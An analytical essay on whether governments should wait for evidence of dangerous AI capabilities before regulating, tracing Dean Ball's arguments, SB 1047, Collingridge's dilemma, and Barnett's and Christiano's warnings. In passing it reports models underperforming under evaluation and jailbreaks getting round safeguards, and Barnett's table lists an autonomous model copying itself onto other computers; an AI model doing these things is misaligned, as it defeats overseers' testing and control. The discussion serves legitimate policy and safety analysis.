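# Waiting for Evidence Before Regulating AI: Will Dangerous Capabilities Give Enough Warning?

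## What waiting means and how advance warning is measured

A wait-and-see policy on artificial intelligence (AI) delays binding rules until there is evidence of serious danger. The debate mostly concerns the most capable general-purpose AI models and the large-scale harm they could enable, such as an attack on a country's computer networks or the making of a biological weapon. Supporters of waiting expect the danger to appear first in tests or small incidents, with enough time left to write a law, but opponents doubt there will be enough time. Much of the dispute is therefore about how long the warning lasts and how long governments take to act on it.

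### Waiting, having no policy, and refusing to regulate

"Wait and see" is an established term in financial regulation. *How Regulators Respond to Fintech* (World Bank, 2020) applies it to regulators who watch an innovation from a distance and step in where and when they see the need. The paper maintains that this is not passive, since regulators are supposed to spend the time learning the technology and training staff while the market is still too small to threaten consumers or the stability of banks. It concedes that "wait and see" has sometimes meant doing nothing, and warns that the approach works only for a limited time. Chinese authorities took it with both mobile payments, which did well, and online lending between individuals, where fraud became widespread.

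The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) applied the idea to AI. Ministers wrote that every country would eventually need legislation, "once understanding of risk has matured", and that Britain would take its time. They feared that rules written before anyone understood the risks would deprive the country of some of the technology's benefits and leave it less able to adapt. Meanwhile, existing regulators kept applying existing law, with £10 million to improve their understanding of AI. A new central team monitored risks across the economy, and a new AI Safety Institute tested the most capable models.

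A government that is waiting for evidence can look from outside like one with no AI policy, since neither has special rules for AI. But under a policy of waiting, someone monitors AI for dangerous capabilities, and what they find can change the law. In both cases, negligence, criminal and contract law apply to AI companies as they do to anyone else.

A permanent refusal to regulate is different again, because no evidence would end it. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, argued for waiting in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay against the California AI safety bill SB 1047. He thought it better to hold off until someone had demonstrated the potential for catastrophe more clearly, and he expected there would then be time to write a better law. He also wrote that he would not be shocked if the evidence came soon, which suggests he was not opposed to regulation on principle.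 Ball later served in the White House as the main staff writer of the American AI Action Plan. In an 80,000 Hours interview in December 2025, he still called himself a sceptic of regulation, and his main fear was locking society into a bad arrangement.

A government that says it is waiting for evidence is in effect refusing to regulate if it will not say what evidence would persuade it, or if it raises the standard of proof each time evidence arrives.

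### Models, benchmarks and evaluations

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of software. Most current models learn to do this from data rather than following rules written by hand. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Because that level changes as the technology advances, a law that refers to "frontier models" without a fixed criterion covers different programs from year to year.

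A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could enable large-scale harm. Researchers look for such capabilities with two kinds of test. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, such as several hundred programming problems, used to score and compare many models. A capability evaluation is meant to find out what a model can do, rather than what it usually does. The two can differ because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses to discuss a toxin may still be able to give the information to a user who gets around the refusal.

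Both kinds of test can mislead. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, reports that models find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions, which inflates their scores. It also describes experiments in which some models performed below their ability when under evaluation. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the capability or that the testers failed to bring it out. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test got a model to do and what the model could do with better tools, prompts, training or computing time.

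Test results can also be inconclusive. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These results did not demonstrate a danger, but the companies acted on them. Whether a government would do the same depends largely on what it has decided beforehand to count as a credible sign.

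### The chain from a capability to a rule in force

Waiting for evidence before regulating relies on five events happening in order: a model gains a dangerous capability, a test detects it, the result reaches an authority with the power to act, the authority adopts a measure, and the measure takes effect.

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern from the moment it exists, whether or not anyone can buy access to it. Security testing therefore has to happen before release, which means developers must open unreleased systems to evaluators they trust, and those evaluators must have the skill to assess them.

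Getting test results to an authority is a separate problem. Bengio and colleagues observe that leading companies have internal models more capable than the ones they offer to the public. These companies also keep much of what they learn from testing to themselves. The evaluation lag is the delay between a capability existing and a valid test result reaching those who must decide. Sometimes no test gives a warning, and the first sign is a crime or an accident. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites scholars who observed that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

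Passing a law then adds further delay. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised the British plan in PoliticsHome for this reason. He estimated that a government takes a year or longer to pass an AI law, and that systems like ChatGPT had gone from a niche research area to mass use in about the same time. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider gap, with the best systems improving significantly from month to month while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

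Warning time is the time between the first credible sign of a dangerous capability and the first serious harm it could cause. Response time is the time between the same sign and the date a government measure takes effect. Waiting works only if warning time exceeds response time. Since both start from the same sign, this means the measure must take effect before the harm occurs. Measuring the two separately is still useful because different remedies change them. Better testing lengthens warning time by revealing the sign earlier, but it doesn't speed up legislation. Drafting a law in advance shortens response time.

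In a hypothetical example, a model gains a dangerous capability in month 0, and somebody uses the model to cause serious harm in month 18 unless a rule prevents it.

| Event (invented dates, in months) | Base case | Earlier test | Rule drafted beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability exists | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test detects it | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Result reaches the authority | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Authority adopts a measure | 14 | 11 | 8 |
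| Measure takes effect | 20 | 17 | 14 |
| Serious harm, if nothing prevents it | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Warning time | 14 | 17 | 14 |
| Response time | 16 | 16 | 10 |

In the base case, the rule arrives two months too late, even though the warning lasted more than a year. If testers find the capability three months sooner and the later steps take just as long, the rule arrives one month early. If testing doesn't improve but the authority has a draft ready and can adopt it in two months instead of eight, the rule arrives four months early.

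A real government has no such table because it cannot know the date of the harm. It has to compare its own slowness, which it can estimate from past laws, with a guess about when the harm will happen. The deadline can also fall earlier than the harm. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition of the same survey, pointed out that nobody can recall all the copies after publication. A restriction on publishing such a model would therefore have to be in force before publication, which might be many months before anyone misused the model.

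Acting quickly also has a drawback, because some signs of danger will be false alarms that prompt a costly response. A government that acts on the faintest sign will respond to more of them. How reliable a sign must be for waiting to be worthwhile requires a separate calculation.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The problem of when to regulate a new technology is older than AI. David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). While a technology is young, society could still control it but does not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

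The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why a technology is hard to control both early and late. Early on, the design is still changing, and many effects appear only once people use the technology on a large scale and adjust their lives and businesses to it. Later, the effects are clear, but people who have a stake in the technology's continuing resist control. Lawyers use a related term, the "pacing problem", for legal institutions' structural inability to keep up with technological change.

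Experience since 1980 refutes a literal reading of the dilemma, which would make all control of technology futile. *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits industrial democracies with remarkable success against pollution and other technological hazards. Often the technology was new but did harm in a familiar way, as when a new factory process emits known chemicals. Regulators usually began late and then caught up. The article says this success depends on nature not collapsing suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime, which amounts to requiring enough warning time. Among the harder cases, it lists technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, a description that fits general-purpose AI rather well.

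*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable either. He wanted societies to prefer decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo. Genus and Stirling add other remedies from his work that later writers have neglected, including keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment early. His advice also applies to laws, since statutes gain defenders too. Ball's fear of locking in a bad regulatory arrangement is the same worry that Collingridge had about technology.

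### The evidence dilemma

In AI policy, the problem is now usually called the "evidence dilemma". In January 2025, Bengio attributed it to rapid and unexpected advances, which force policymakers to weigh risks without much scientific evidence. Early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk, for instance if capabilities leapt suddenly.

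The 2026 edition keeps the dilemma but explains it differently. Bengio and colleagues now stress that AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. They attribute this to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that developers hold and outsiders lack. The executive summary, the chapter on risk management and the glossary no longer mention a sudden leap in capabilities when they state the dilemma. The 2026 edition also presents acting early as riskier, because premature measures may be harmful as well as ineffective, and may become entrenched.

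After this 2026 revision, a defender of waiting has to show more than smooth progress, because capability can rise steadily and still outpace slow tests and slow reporting. Under the 2025 wording, someone who expected smooth progress could discount the most serious example.

The evidence dilemma also differs from Collingridge's, in which a late regulator knows about the harm but lacks the power to overcome the interests behind the technology. In the evidence dilemma, a government may have all the power it needs but learn of the harm too late to use it.

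Neither edition of the survey recommends a policy, but the 2025 edition mentions two kinds of arrangement that may ease the dilemma. Some trigger particular safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that well-designed policy can speed up the growth of evidence. If so, the length of the warning depends partly on what governments do while they wait.

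There are three positions on these questions. The first is that governments should delay binding rules on frontier models until someone has shown the danger, because there will be time to respond. The second is that they should impose such rules before then, for example by requiring developers to demonstrate safety before release, because the warning may be too short or never come. The third is that they should build up testing, reporting and legal powers now, but restrict models only when a trigger occurs. A trigger, also called an if-then commitment, is a test result or event, agreed in advance, that brings a prepared restriction into force.

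## The case for waiting until danger is shown

Much of the public argument over when to regulate AI began with SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and the legislature passed that August. The final version covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from biological or chemical weapons, or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Outside auditors would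 have checked compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

Dean Ball pointed out in his Hyperdimensional essay that the bill applied to no model that the public could use at the time. Most of its supporters agreed that existing models did not pose the threats they had in mind, so their case rested on models that nobody had built yet. Ball therefore considered the bill premature. Public policy is expensive, he wrote, and he wanted "reasonable assurance", a favourite phrase of the bill's supporters, that the benefit would justify the cost. He also thought a state legislature was the wrong body to regulate frontier models. The federal government was better placed to do it, he argued, and real evidence of danger would push it to act.

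He also had narrower complaints, which he later explained in his 80,000 Hours interview. He thought the liability provisions came too early, and he disliked choosing which models to regulate by the amount of computation used in training, a measure he expected to "age really poorly". Late amendments softened his opposition, and by the end he opposed the bill only moderately and saw a plausible case for it.

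Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. In his veto message, he agreed with Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

### The three beliefs

Supporters of SB 1047 told Ball that by the time the risk was clear, it would be too late to act. He replied in the Hyperdimensional essay that this argument depends on three assumptions, all of which must hold. The first is that future models will leap from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe on the scale the bill described. The second is that those models will be uncontrolled. The third is that policymakers will remain indifferent while all this happens, over a period he put at 6 to 18 months.

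Ball found a sudden leap in danger most believable for cyberattacks. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the size and value of the target than on the attacker's skill, so a model that becomes good enough at hacking to be useful could do a great deal of harm at once. Larger targets usually have better security, but automated searches might find valuable targets with weak security. He was more doubtful about biology, because making a weapon takes equipment and many physical steps that a model cannot supply, but he accepted that a model might give a motivated group meaningful help, for instance in making a more dangerous version of the COVID virus.

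He was much less willing to believe that nobody would control such a model. He saw four ways that someone could control it, any one of which would be enough.

Closed developers such as OpenAI led the field at the time, though a frontier model could still be released with published weights from the start. Training one cost billions of dollars, and Ball thought only a fanatic would spend that much and then give away a model that could cause a catastrophe.

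Alternatively, a closed developer might guard its model badly. Ball answered that these companies can watch how customers use their models and cut off those who misuse them. OpenAI had already announced that it had found malicious users from China, Russia and Iran. Someone who wants forbidden help generally has to jailbreak the model (get around its safeguards), and repeated attempts leave a pattern the developer can detect. Ball conceded that there were no good statistics on how quickly companies notice and stop misuse.

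Open developers might also copy a dangerous closed model and publish the result. Ball doubted that Meta or the French company Mistral would do so with investors and the public watching. He was also impressed by the testing Meta described for its Llama 3.1 model. But he again left open the possibility that an open model might have a hidden capability that shows up only when someone has full access to the weights.

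Finally, a hostile group or state might build the model itself. A terrorist group would struggle to find the resources. A hostile government could find them, but a lawsuit from California's attorney general would be unlikely to deter it, so this possibility was not a reason to pass SB 1047.

Ball did not believe that governments would stay indifferent. He granted that Washington handles slow crises badly, such as the federal debt, immigration and military readiness, but wrote that when it feels threatened it "tends to lash out aggressively". His example was how quickly it took control of daily life in the pandemic. He thought the government could seize a laboratory's computers and intellectual property almost immediately under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. California's legislature had come close to enacting SB 1047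 without any demonstration of danger, which suggested to Ball that it would move quickly once it had one.

### What a later rule gains

If there is time, waiting also lets a legislature write a rule to fit the danger it has seen. Ball gave an example in the September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Researchers want models that go on learning new skills after training. They might achieve this by letting a model keep an enormous amount of text in view while it works, which would require little change to existing ways of governing models. Or the model might rewrite its own weights as it works, so that the program in use next month would differ from the one that somebody tested. Rules for one design could be useless for the other, and Ball did not want to commit to either in advance.

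A badly aimed rule also does lasting damage, because companies and officials build on it. Ball worried especially about open models. He thought they might keep a few very rich AI companies from gaining too much power over everyone else, and that early regulation could cripple open models before anyone knew whether he was right. He admitted that they might turn out to be "actually terrible", and saw that uncertainty as a reason to keep the choice open, an advantage economists call option value. He also had doubts about building new duties onto old institutions, because he expected advanced AI to change how government works.

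Ball does accept early action when the problem is well defined. Mathematicians know that a large enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, so he approved of the government setting standards for replacements before one exists. He also favoured building up defences against biological and cyber attacks. But he resisted governing AI systems as a whole based on a forecast. He would bet his own money on a forecast he was 60 or 70 per cent confident in, but he wanted considerably more confidence before recommending a law that binds everyone. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested to him that AI will keep changing and that the moment of clarity may never come.

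In the Hyperdimensional essay, Ball also argued that regulating AI because of almost entirely speculative risks could set a precedent. He expected many promising technologies in the coming decade, and legislators could regulate those on the same grounds. He added that language models might disappoint, as earlier AI breakthroughs had. Researchers have repeatedly taken a breakthrough as a sign that human-level AI was close, only for progress to stall in an "AI winter".

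The worry about precedent still has force, but an AI winter now looks less likely. By the time of the interview, Ball himself expected systems of the existing type to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He also saw an 80 per cent or greater chance that superintelligence, meaning AI better than people in every cognitive domain, would arrive within 20 years. Past failed forecasts are a reason to distrust confident dates, but a government that waits because earlier forecasts predicted progress too soon may be unprepared if AI advances faster than forecasters expect.

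### The argument from slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a different reason for expecting enough time. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Invention may be fast, but adoption is slower because a hospital or a bank has to change its procedures and retrain its staff before it can rely on a new tool. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their factories around the new motors, which took decades.

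If AI spreads in the same way, its largest effects will build up over decades, and governments can correct course as those effects appear. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose drastic measures against speculative risks. But they want governments to gather evidence now and to make society better able to absorb shocks, so their position is closer to preparing in advance than to simply waiting.

Ball makes a similar argument about the armed forces. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he dismissed stories of an overnight AI takeover partly because military equipment is replaced so slowly. He estimated that connecting it all to a common system would take 15 or 20 years. Some American nuclear submarines will stay in service into the 2050s. He recalled that during his months in the White House, the difficulty was getting the military to use AI at all.

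The argument from slow adoption is a good one for harms that require an institution to hand its decisions over to a machine. It is much weaker for misuse, because a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network can use AI without an institution's approval. Slow adoption may even help the criminal if the hospital takes months to install security updates. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use the same AI tools to find weaknesses first. That is true, but safety then depends on defenders adopting AI faster than attackers do, and the two researchers' own account of large organisations gives little reason to expect that.

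### Are the three beliefs independent?

Much of the strength of Ball's argument comes from requiring all three beliefs to be true together. But the beliefs are plainly not independent, so it is a mistake to multiply their probabilities and conclude that the combination is very unlikely. A developer surprised by a new capability has had no chance to design safeguards against it or to teach its monitoring staff what to look for. An open developer might publish the weights before anyone thinks to run the right test. Officials also lose time, because a sudden leap gives them no series of weaker models to learn from.

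Some invented figures illustrate how much this matters. Out of 1,000 imagined futures, a leap in capability occurs in 300, dangerous models are uncontrolled in 300, and governments act too late in 300. The table counts the futures in which these problems occur together, first assuming they are unrelated, and then assuming a leap makes the other two more likely.

| Futures out of 1,000 (invented figures) | Unrelated | Leap makes the others likelier |
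|---|---|---|
| A leap occurs | 300 | 300 |
| A leap occurs and the model is uncontrolled | 90 | 180 |
| A leap occurs, the model is uncontrolled and government acts too late | 27 | 144 |

In the middle column, each step leaves 30 per cent of the futures from the step above. In the right-hand column, 60 per cent of the leaps produce an uncontrolled model, and government is too late in 80 per cent of those cases. The chance of disaster rises from under 3 per cent to over 14 per cent. None of the three beliefs is more probable on its own, because the remaining uncontrolled models and late governments occur in futures without a leap.

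Two of Ball's conditions are also stricter than necessary. A government that is alarmed rather than indifferent may still fail because it needs more time than the warning allows. The 2026 version of the evidence dilemma implies that a leap is not essential either. If a leap were not required, the middle column would count every future with an uncontrolled model and a late government, which would raise its total from 27 to 90.

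The best reply on Ball's behalf is that a leap might make governments act faster. If, as he says, they neglect slow crises and overreact to sudden ones, a shocking new capability would prompt them to act. If government were too late in only 10 per cent of the 180 futures with a leap and an uncontrolled model, the total would fall to 18, below the figure for unrelated events. A developer that finds the capability before release can also hold the model back, so a leap inside a company need not reach the rest of the world. And however closely the three beliefs are linked, the probability that all three are true cannot exceed the probability of the least likely one. Someone who is nearly certain that governments would act in time can therefore accept the objection and still prefer to wait.

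So the argument depends mainly on whether a government would act before the harm if a dangerous capability appeared suddenly and its developer had poor control of it, and less on how believable each claim is on its own. Ball's evidence that it would act in time is mainly the pandemic and the government's legal powers. This shows that the US government can move fast once officials are alarmed, but not that they would be alarmed early enough.

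### Ball's position since 2024

Ball changed his mind about legislation sooner than readers of his essay might have expected. Within about a month of the last amendments to SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Ball told 80,000 Hours that after using o1 he thought superhuman mathematics or coding was well within sight. He later supported SB 53, Wiener's more modest successor to the vetoed bill, though it kept the computation threshold he disliked. He did not regret the delay, since no catastrophe had occurred in the meantime that SB 1047 would have averted. This is a rather weak defence of waiting, because the bill's supporters were worried about later models, and a year without catastrophe was to be expected whether or not they were right.

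In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and restricted access to it. Dean Ball's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), written the following month, describes powerful newcomers in Washington suddenly taking notice of advanced AI and a policy reset under way. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution, he recalled expecting models with "scary cyber capabilities" in late 2025 or early 2026. This is awkward for the case for waiting, because one of its ablest defenders made a sound forecast of the danger while opposing laws based on forecasts.

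By then Ball was calling for legislation. Currier (2026), in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough*, reproduces the opening of a New York Times essay by Ball and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. They wrote that AI posed immediate risks to national security and that "Washington lacks urgency." They also wanted Congress to require independent expert bodies to audit developers' safety claims under government supervision. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* attacked this proposal as a gift to Anthropic. Ball's position was consistent with the 2024 essay, which had allowed for policy to change if there was evidence of danger.

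Ball liked the government's next steps much less. In June the Trump administration set up a voluntary testing programme and then, within weeks, used export controls against Fable, the commercial version of Mythos, after officials learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic had to withdraw the model worldwide. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Ball compared this to a country with no drug regulator suddenly banning a medicine because a few patients have gone to hospital. He asked Congress for a technocratic law that would restrain the government as well as the industry. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he also complained that the voluntary programme had become compulsory licensing in practice, and that not even the administration knew what a company must do to qualify. Delay also costs developers money, he argued in a passage quoted by Willison (2026),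 because they recoup much of the expense of training in the few months before rivals catch up.

By this time, Ball had a stake in these questions. OpenAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, had hired him to lead a new policy team, Dina reported on 19 June in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (2026). He kept the right to publish his own views, according to the Cognitive Revolution podcast.

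These events support his 2024 prediction that the government would not stay indifferent, and if anything he underestimated how forcefully it would act. But they weaken his prediction that waiting would produce a better law, based on evidence and aimed at the likeliest risks. When the evidence arrived, the executive branch improvised. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* attributes this to the years without legislation, during which researchers had warned that models would come to matter for national security. Some opponents of heavy regulation now want a statute too. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post on the libertarian Cato Institute's blog, urges the incoming Congress to pass light-touch rules that address the core concerns without sacrificing innovation.

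A fast reaction to a hacking model also doesn't prove that governments could react in time to other dangers. A Lawfare article suggests that a few weeks' notice might have been enough for defenders against Mythos. Vaccines, stockpiles and protective equipment take far longer to prepare, so the same notice of a biological threat could be of little use. Governments also cannot recall an open model once it has been released, however fast they respond.

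## The case for acting before danger is shown

Supporters of early rules make four general arguments besides the problem that nobody can recall an open model once it is released. The four rest on different premises, so a reader can reject one and still accept the others.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that estimates of AI extinction risk are too uncertain to guide policy. They also argued that a state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replied that this principle would invalidate much existing law. Governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities.

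Tokson, a law professor, recommends a rule called maximin for choosing when the odds are unknown. A policymaker compares the worst outcome each policy could lead to and picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If a technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and regulation would reduce that risk, a policymaker following maximin would regulate now rather than wait for better estimates. Tokson thought SB 1047 was a small step in the right direction.

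The rule is easy to apply, as some invented values show, but it is also easy to turn around.

| Outcome (invented values) | Wait | Regulate early |
|---|---|---|
| AI turns out to be safe | 10 | 6 |
| AI turns out to be dangerous | −100 | −20 |
| Early rules end AI progress for good | 10 | −120 |

On the first two rows, maximin favors regulation, because its worst outcome is −20 and the worst outcome of waiting is −100. Adding the third row makes maximin favor waiting, however unlikely the outcome in that row is. A rule that ignores probability will forbid almost any new drug, machine or regulation for which someone can imagine a bad enough outcome.

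Some people do believe in the third row. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause would break the momentum of investment and probably bring on an AI winter, and considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks it unlikely that society would stop AI and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time. She considers the stakes of regulating too much minuscule compared with those of regulating too little.

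Grace seems right about modest measures, since a duty to write a safety protocol is very unlikely to end AI progress. But that is a judgement about likelihood, which maximin was supposed to avoid. Tokson needs such judgements too, because he limits the rule to "nontrivial" risks and concedes that regulation could be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the benefits it impedes outweigh the harms.

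He also defends the estimates themselves. He divides extinction by AI into three stages: someone builds AI with abilities beyond those of humans, its goals diverge from ours, and it displaces us as humans have displaced other species. Each stage has precedents, he argues, so a forecaster can estimate the three probabilities and multiply them. This works only if each estimate assumes that the earlier stages have happened. He says that most AI experts in a recent survey put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more. If a government believes a figure close to that, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits justifies considerable precaution without relying on maximin.

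### Losing the power to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they all came to agree that they should. His argument doesn't require showing that AI is dangerous, only that the ability to stop it is worth keeping. This is an argument from option value, which economists have studied for irreversible choices. Ball appealed to the same idea as a reason not to write rules.

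Barnett starts from a plan under which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that weakens the ban, and inspect one another. Existing models could keep running. The plan targets training because it is conspicuous. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett names 15 developments that could defeat the plan or make it much harder to carry out.

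| Development | How it weakens restraint | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips spread | Smuggled, stockpiled or military chips escape tracking | With difficulty |
| Chip production spreads | Inspectors have too many factories to watch | With difficulty |
| Owners defeat chip monitoring | Rival states stop trusting the monitors | Yes |
| Distributed training improves | Developers train one large model across many small, permitted sites | With difficulty |
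| Algorithms improve | Dangerous models need less computation than the ban covers | Almost impossible |
| New methods appear | Models gain ability from a new design or from running longer | Almost impossible |
| Research limits fail | Researchers move abroad, or states hide their programmes | With difficulty |
| Someone trains a dangerous model | Governments must police its use as well as training | Almost impossible |
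| Its weights get out | Anyone with a small group of chips can run it | Almost impossible |
| An autonomous model gets out | It finds computers and copies itself onto them | Almost impossible |
| Society depends on AI | Restraint becomes costly and unpopular | With difficulty |
| AI companies gain influence | They lobby against restraint | Yes |
| States refuse inspection | No country can trust the others to comply | Yes |
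| Penalties lack credibility | States expect to get away with violations | Yes |
| World politics changes | War or new AI powers rule out a US–China bargain | With difficulty |

Chips are a problem even if most stay in large, known data centres, because the untracked remainder could be enough for one hidden training run. A government that expects a ban may also stockpile chips beforehand, so discussing restraint in advance can make it harder to achieve.

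As algorithms improve, the training runs that inspectors look for get smaller. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, and at the fastest, in under 14 months. If a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model, governments could no longer control AI by controlling computation.

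A dangerous model is very hard to get rid of once it has been trained. Training normally puts copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even a developer that deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to a rival government. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, adds that if a company finds its model too dangerous to release, others can still steal it. It proposes that states define beforehand which systems nobody should build.

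Automated research combines several of these problems. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to build a harmful successor, even if the model itself is harmless. Such a model could discover better algorithms just by running, without a giant training run for inspectors to detect. Few enough people can advance the frontier today that a government could interview them regularly about their work, but interviews would not reveal what a model was doing. Companies also have a strong incentive to build such models because the models' danger is less obvious.

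Barnett says nobody knows where the points of no return lie, so governments should act before they see one. He recommends tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing ways to monitor them, making companies report capabilities and incidents, and negotiating with China. He considers the costs relatively small and says these measures would not halt AI development.

That moderation makes the proposals easier to accept, but it also leaves a gap in the argument. Algorithms would keep improving while governments counted chips, and Barnett rates this progress as almost impossible to reverse. If governments are losing the option to act for that reason, they would have to restrict research or training soon, which would be much more burdensome. Preparation alone would preserve less of that option than his title suggests. As part of the preparation, Barnett also suggests limiting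 chip sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power remotely, but this would strengthen the few large companies whose power already worried Ball.

Barnett also gives reasons to find some items in the table less alarming. The supply chain for advanced chips is extremely concentrated, and new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. Leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI would probably be willing to enforce the same limits on others.

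### Delay that multiplies the damage

A complex system has many interacting parts, and knowing the parts is not enough to predict how the whole will behave. A power cut can bring down the internet, for example, and that outage can then cause more power cuts. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that AI increasingly fits this description. Many products share one underlying model, so a single defect can appear in all of them at once and spread to anything connected to them.

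In such a system, they write, the costs of delay are often "multiplicative", while those of early action are often "linear and additive". Suppose a fault in an automated trading tool affects 10 firms and the number doubles every week. After ten weeks it affects 10,240 firms, 1,024 times as many as at the start. A safeguard costing £1 million a week would have cost £10 million over the same period.

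Kolt and his co-authors also conclude that regulators may have to settle for incomplete evidence. More information usually makes for a better decision, but in a spreading crisis the case for a strong measure can weaken as knowledge improves. Closing a border, for example, does the most good before a disease has spread widely, when officials know least about it.

The contrast between harms that multiply and losses that only add up is less clear in practice. A spreading fault eventually runs out of firms to affect, and engineers may disconnect the tool before then. The losses from early action can also multiply, because a rule that delays a useful model delays the discoveries people would have made with it and the later discoveries that would have built on them. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that precaution gives up too many of a technology's benefits, but answer that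 cost-benefit analysis can support precaution "in certain cases", depending mainly on how closely AI is connected to other systems.

Their examples also start later than the argument might suggest, after some sign of danger has appeared. Officials who close a border already know that there is a disease. In the paper's hypothetical example of low-burden early action, regulators demand extra safeguards after interim results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. This is a good argument against waiting for final proof, but it doesn't show that governments should act without any sign of danger. It fits well with evidence-seeking rules like those Stephen Casper and colleagues propose.

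### A transition too fast to steer

Paul Christiano expects little time to respond because AI is increasingly doing the work of building AI. Better models do more and better research, which produces still better models. Christiano once led alignment research (making models do what people intend) at OpenAI, later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and joined the OpenAI foundation's board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) forecast fully automated AI research in several months to several years, but called the forecast extremely uncertain.

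By November 2026 Paul Christiano sounded more urgent. Speaking as a private citizen in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if the industry did not slow down. He thought the risk of AI taking over in that year was nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers went at full speed. He doubted that risk assessment and governance were mature enough for people to notice when things started to go wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth.

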